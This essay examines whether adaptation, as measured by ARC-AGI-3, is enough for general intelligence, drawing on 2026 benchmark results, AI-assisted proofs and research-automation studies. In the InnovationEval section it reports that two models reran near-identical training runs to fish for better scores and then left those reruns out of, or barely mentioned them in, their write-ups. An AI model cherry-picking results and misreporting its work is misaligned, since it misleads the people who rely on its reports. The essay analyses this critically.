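Chollet has long held that adaptation is necessary for general intelligence. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues called it "the core mode of intelligence", and in April *ARC-AGI-3* reserved the term AGI for systems that match people both in the range of skills they can learn and in how efficiently they learn them. Adaptation is necessary nearly by definition in that case, because a system that never learns anything new can't be good at acquiring skills. It is also plausible that adaptation is necessary without that definition, since most jobs eventually involve a situation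 nobody prepared for. How often that happens depends on how much of the job a developer can cover in advance.

The claim that adaptation is sufficient for general intelligence is harder to defend. ARC Prize came closest to making it in December 2025, when it wrote that "refinement is intelligence" from the perspective of information theory, but it added that AGI still needed new ideas. By ARC Prize's definition, a system that could learn every human skill as efficiently as people do would be AGI. But no test covers every human skill, and ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. In September, after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, ARC Prize published an analysis, reviewed by Chollet and Mike Knoop, that described Astra as a step change in capability but did not claim that it was AGI.

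The foundation doesn't think adaptation was the last missing ingredient either. In January Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI still needed new ideas, such as ways to separate knowledge from reasoning, and by December the foundation was designing a test of invention. Patel thinks the missing ingredient is learning that lasts from one task to the next, and Sutskever thinks it is better generalisation. Case and Danger favour adding symbolic reasoning to neural networks, although the leading models already write and run programs when their harness supports it.

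### How the forecasts turned out

Chollet and the foundation have made several predictions that the events of 2026 can test.

| Forecast | When | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI would need many more moves than people, even in games it solved | Before March 2026 | Failed for the best models |
| High accuracy on the grid puzzles was mainly an engineering problem | January 2026 | Consistent with the scores |
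| Efficiency on those puzzles still depended on new scientific ideas | January 2026 | Unclear |
| General improvements from harnesses would move into commercial systems | January 2026 | Happened with retained reasoning |
| Efficient adaptation that produces paradigm-shifting innovation was science fiction | January 2026 | Largely untested |

The failed forecast matters because the foundation had chosen the number of moves to measure how efficiently a system learns, and Chollet defines intelligence as that efficiency. Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, though the forecast still holds for systems that search by brute force.

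The score leaves out energy, and people use far less of it than Astra. ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of energy per game, at the price of electricity. Astra's best run cost $342 per game, roughly half a million times as much. This exaggerates the gap, because Astra's price has to cover much more than electricity. But it shows that Astra's advantage is in how little experience it needs, not in its overall use of resources.

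The forecast about science fiction is difficult to check. Chollet and colleagues applied it to machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation", and *ARC-AGI-3* still placed such machines "well outside our reach" in April. Neither statement specifies how efficient the adaptation must be or what counts as a new paradigm, so a defender of the forecast could dismiss almost any discovery as too small or too inefficiently made.

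### Proofs of famous open problems

The best evidence against that forecast comes from mathematics in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Neither result had a known proof that a model could have memorised.

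Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees these proofs as evidence that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. The team also thinks the proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including exploration, planning and memory. The proofs fit the team's view of knowledge coverage, since mathematics has a huge literature and formal proofs can be checked exactly.

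It is less clear whether the proofs count as paradigm-shifting. Bernhard Riemann connected the zeros of a particular function to the primes and guessed where those zeros lie. Proving the guess is a different achievement from thinking of it, and AI began with the question already stated. The distinction isn't sharp, because a hard proof may require new concepts. It is also uncertain how much of the Navier–Stokes idea came from AI. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

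The search for the proof wasn't obviously efficient either. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent. But many mathematicians had spent years on the problem without solving it, so the figure doesn't show that people are more efficient.

An earlier result raises a different problem for the claim that adaptation is necessary. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks of points and lines. Yet Sol scored only 7.78% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. If the games measure adaptation well, a model can make an important discovery with very little of it. A better explanation may be that Sol adapted well within a long chain of reasoning but lost its progress in the games because the official harness didn't keep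 its reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, since Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games even when its reasoning was kept.

### Paid work and original research

Performance on ordinary jobs is the clearest evidence that mastering the games isn't enough. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

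Astra can therefore master nearly every hidden game but complete only about a fifth of these projects to a professional standard. Some of the failures may have causes other than an inability to learn. For example, an agent might understand a video project perfectly but be unable to tell that the sound is out of sync with the picture. That would support the view that general intelligence takes more than adaptation. However, the best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so the index doesn't show a fixed limit.

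In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. This is much higher than 21%, but the tasks and scoring differ. A model that meets two thirds of the requirements gets most of the marks, while a client might reject the same work. Hong and colleagues also note that many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, so high scores can overstate how useful a system is.

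Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer to measuring invention. It tests whether a model can make a discovery in AI research comparable to one in a paper it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access to devise a new way to improve a trained model. The researchers compared the models' techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

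Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of it, but the technique also slowed training considerably. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the extra time and excluded gains that fell outside the task, the figure was 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Newer models struggled even when the method was probably in their training data. Astra, whose training data likely included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still didn't match the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out a research idea as well as coming up with one. These results concern a single discovery, so the percentages may be quite different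 for other discoveries. They also can't show whether Astra would have invented something comparable to SDPO on its own.

*别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes how Sayash Kapoor's group at Princeton gave the research questions behind two new conference papers to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each project. It ran hundreds of experiments and wrote plausible literature reviews, but the researchers who had written the original papers gave its two projects 2 and 1 out of 6. These judges knew the questions especially well, but they may have been tough on rival answers to them.

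The system's mistakes are more informative than its marks. It settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't reconsider it when its method failed. It also reviewed its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing budget unused. These are largely failures to adapt, which supports the claim that research requires adaptation. But Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that masters the games would make the same mistakes.

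A narrower test gave a much better result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight unpublished AI research problems, which a separate coding agent then carried out. It measured how much computation a model's experiments needed to match the best human expert's score on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much computation as the best expert, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The lead may be small, but the measure closely resembles Chollet's idea of learning efficiency.

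The TasteVal and InnovationEval results are compatible, because a model could be better than experts at choosing the next experiment and still fail at a whole project. In TasteVal, someone else had chosen the problem and a fixed agent wrote the code, whereas InnovationEval required the model to do everything from the first idea to a working technique.

### Adapting without a reliable judge

Another objection is that adaptation works only when the system gets feedback on whether it is improving. A game provides this by advancing to the next level, and a proof checker by accepting or rejecting each step, but a freelance designer often learns what the client thinks only after delivering the work. Chollet and colleagues accept much of this objection, since they make verifiable feedback one of the two conditions for reliable automation.

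InnovationEval shows that an imperfect score can cause nearly as much trouble as having no score. Fable 5 and Sol both repeated almost identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its own.

Suppose a technique has no effect, and its measured score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 independent runs will score about 1.9 points above the true average. A system that reports only that run seems to have made progress, and if it builds on the result, it will be learning from noise. More computation makes the problem worse unless the system repeats the test on fresh data.

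Judging new ideas automatically is even harder. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who assessed AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists about which ideas were good. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings beat the leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

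The lack of a verifier therefore looks difficult but not impossible to overcome, since people can sometimes train a judge where no exact check exists. But the judge will inherit their preferences, and Evans found that scientists favoured ideas resembling their own and valued probability over novelty. A system trained to score well with such a judge might become less inventive.

### Whether success on puzzles carries over

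Some critics doubt that high scores show the intended kind of reasoning even on the puzzles. A solver can get the right grid from a rule the puzzle's author didn't intend, such as the bounding-box rule in the coloured-corner puzzle. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2025) asked models to both solve ConceptARC puzzles and explain their rules. When the grids were given as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but the best models' rules often relied on surface features and captured the intended idea far less often than people's rules did.

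The study also found the opposite error when the models received the puzzles as images. Their accuracy fell sharply, but many of the rules they wrote were correct and they failed to apply them. Accuracy alone can therefore overrate a model in one format and underrate it in another. The rule a model writes may not match the process that produced its answer, which is also a problem when studying people.

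This objection is stronger for the grid puzzles than for the games. A grid puzzle may have only one test input, so a shortcut may need to work only once. A game's later levels build on its earlier ones, which should expose many false rules. Astra's notes also described mechanisms, lengths and controls rather than arbitrary pixel patterns. Beger and colleagues tested models from before ARC-AGI-3, so their results don't show how often the latest models use shortcuts.

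Even when a system understands a game correctly, its success may not predict how well it will handle other unfamiliar situations, because the games leave out language and culture. A new employee, for example, has to work out what colleagues want and which written rules everyone ignores.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models get better at a complex board game with experience. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that they struggled to improve. The leading models were also doing badly at ARC-AGI-3 that month, so the two results were consistent. Testing whether the models that have since mastered ARC-AGI-3 also learn the board game would be a better check.

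### A broader definition of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares the range and proficiency of AI's abilities with those of a well-educated adult. Its framework comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of the work that separated fluid from crystallised intelligence. The framework divides cognitive ability into ten areas worth 10% each. On-the-spot reasoning, the area closest to fluid intelligence, is only one of these, alongside others such as knowledge, mathematics, vision and hearing.

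GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. For on-the-spot reasoning, the ability Chollet emphasises, GPT-4 scored zero out of ten and GPT-5, released two years later, scored seven. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A perfect reasoning score alone would have raised GPT-5's total to only 60%.

A defender of Chollet could reply that the list mixes the ability to learn with products of learning, such as knowledge and mathematical skill, which an efficient enough learner would acquire. The reply is less convincing for long-term memory, because a system that forgets each lesson can't build one skill on another. Adaptation within a single task is therefore not sufficient for general intelligence, but if adaptation also includes lasting changes, the long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is part of it.

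The percentages depend on weighting every area equally, and an average can hide a severe weakness. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would score 90%, even though an employer would have to brief it again every day.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving goalposts

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, targets what the foundation calls the invention gap. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas rather than applying known ones, and the foundation hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. In September ARC Prize was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems.

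Critics can fairly ask whether any score would satisfy the foundation. It introduced a harder puzzle set when models began to solve the first, then moved to games, and is now moving to tests of invention. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target".

The charge isn't entirely fair, because Chollet gave a stopping point in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The foundation's refusal to call Astra AGI is also consistent with the warning it gave when it launched ARC-AGI-3.

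Under Chollet's criterion, a single blind spot, such as a visual trick that fools every model, would keep AI from qualifying as AGI indefinitely, even if it surpassed people at everything else. The criterion also counts only tasks that people find easy, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not help meet it. It therefore works much better as a way to find what AI still lacks than as a definition of general intelligence.

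ARC-AGI-4's tasks will have to stay easy for ordinary people. Very few people start a scientific revolution, so an AI system that can't do so isn't missing an ability that most people have. But people do invent in smaller ways, for instance when a child makes up a game or someone without a screwdriver uses a coin. If AI failed at tasks like these, it would be strong evidence of a missing ability. The foundation would also need a reliable way to score answers that nobody had thought of before, and Evans's results suggest that current models can't yet be trusted to score them.
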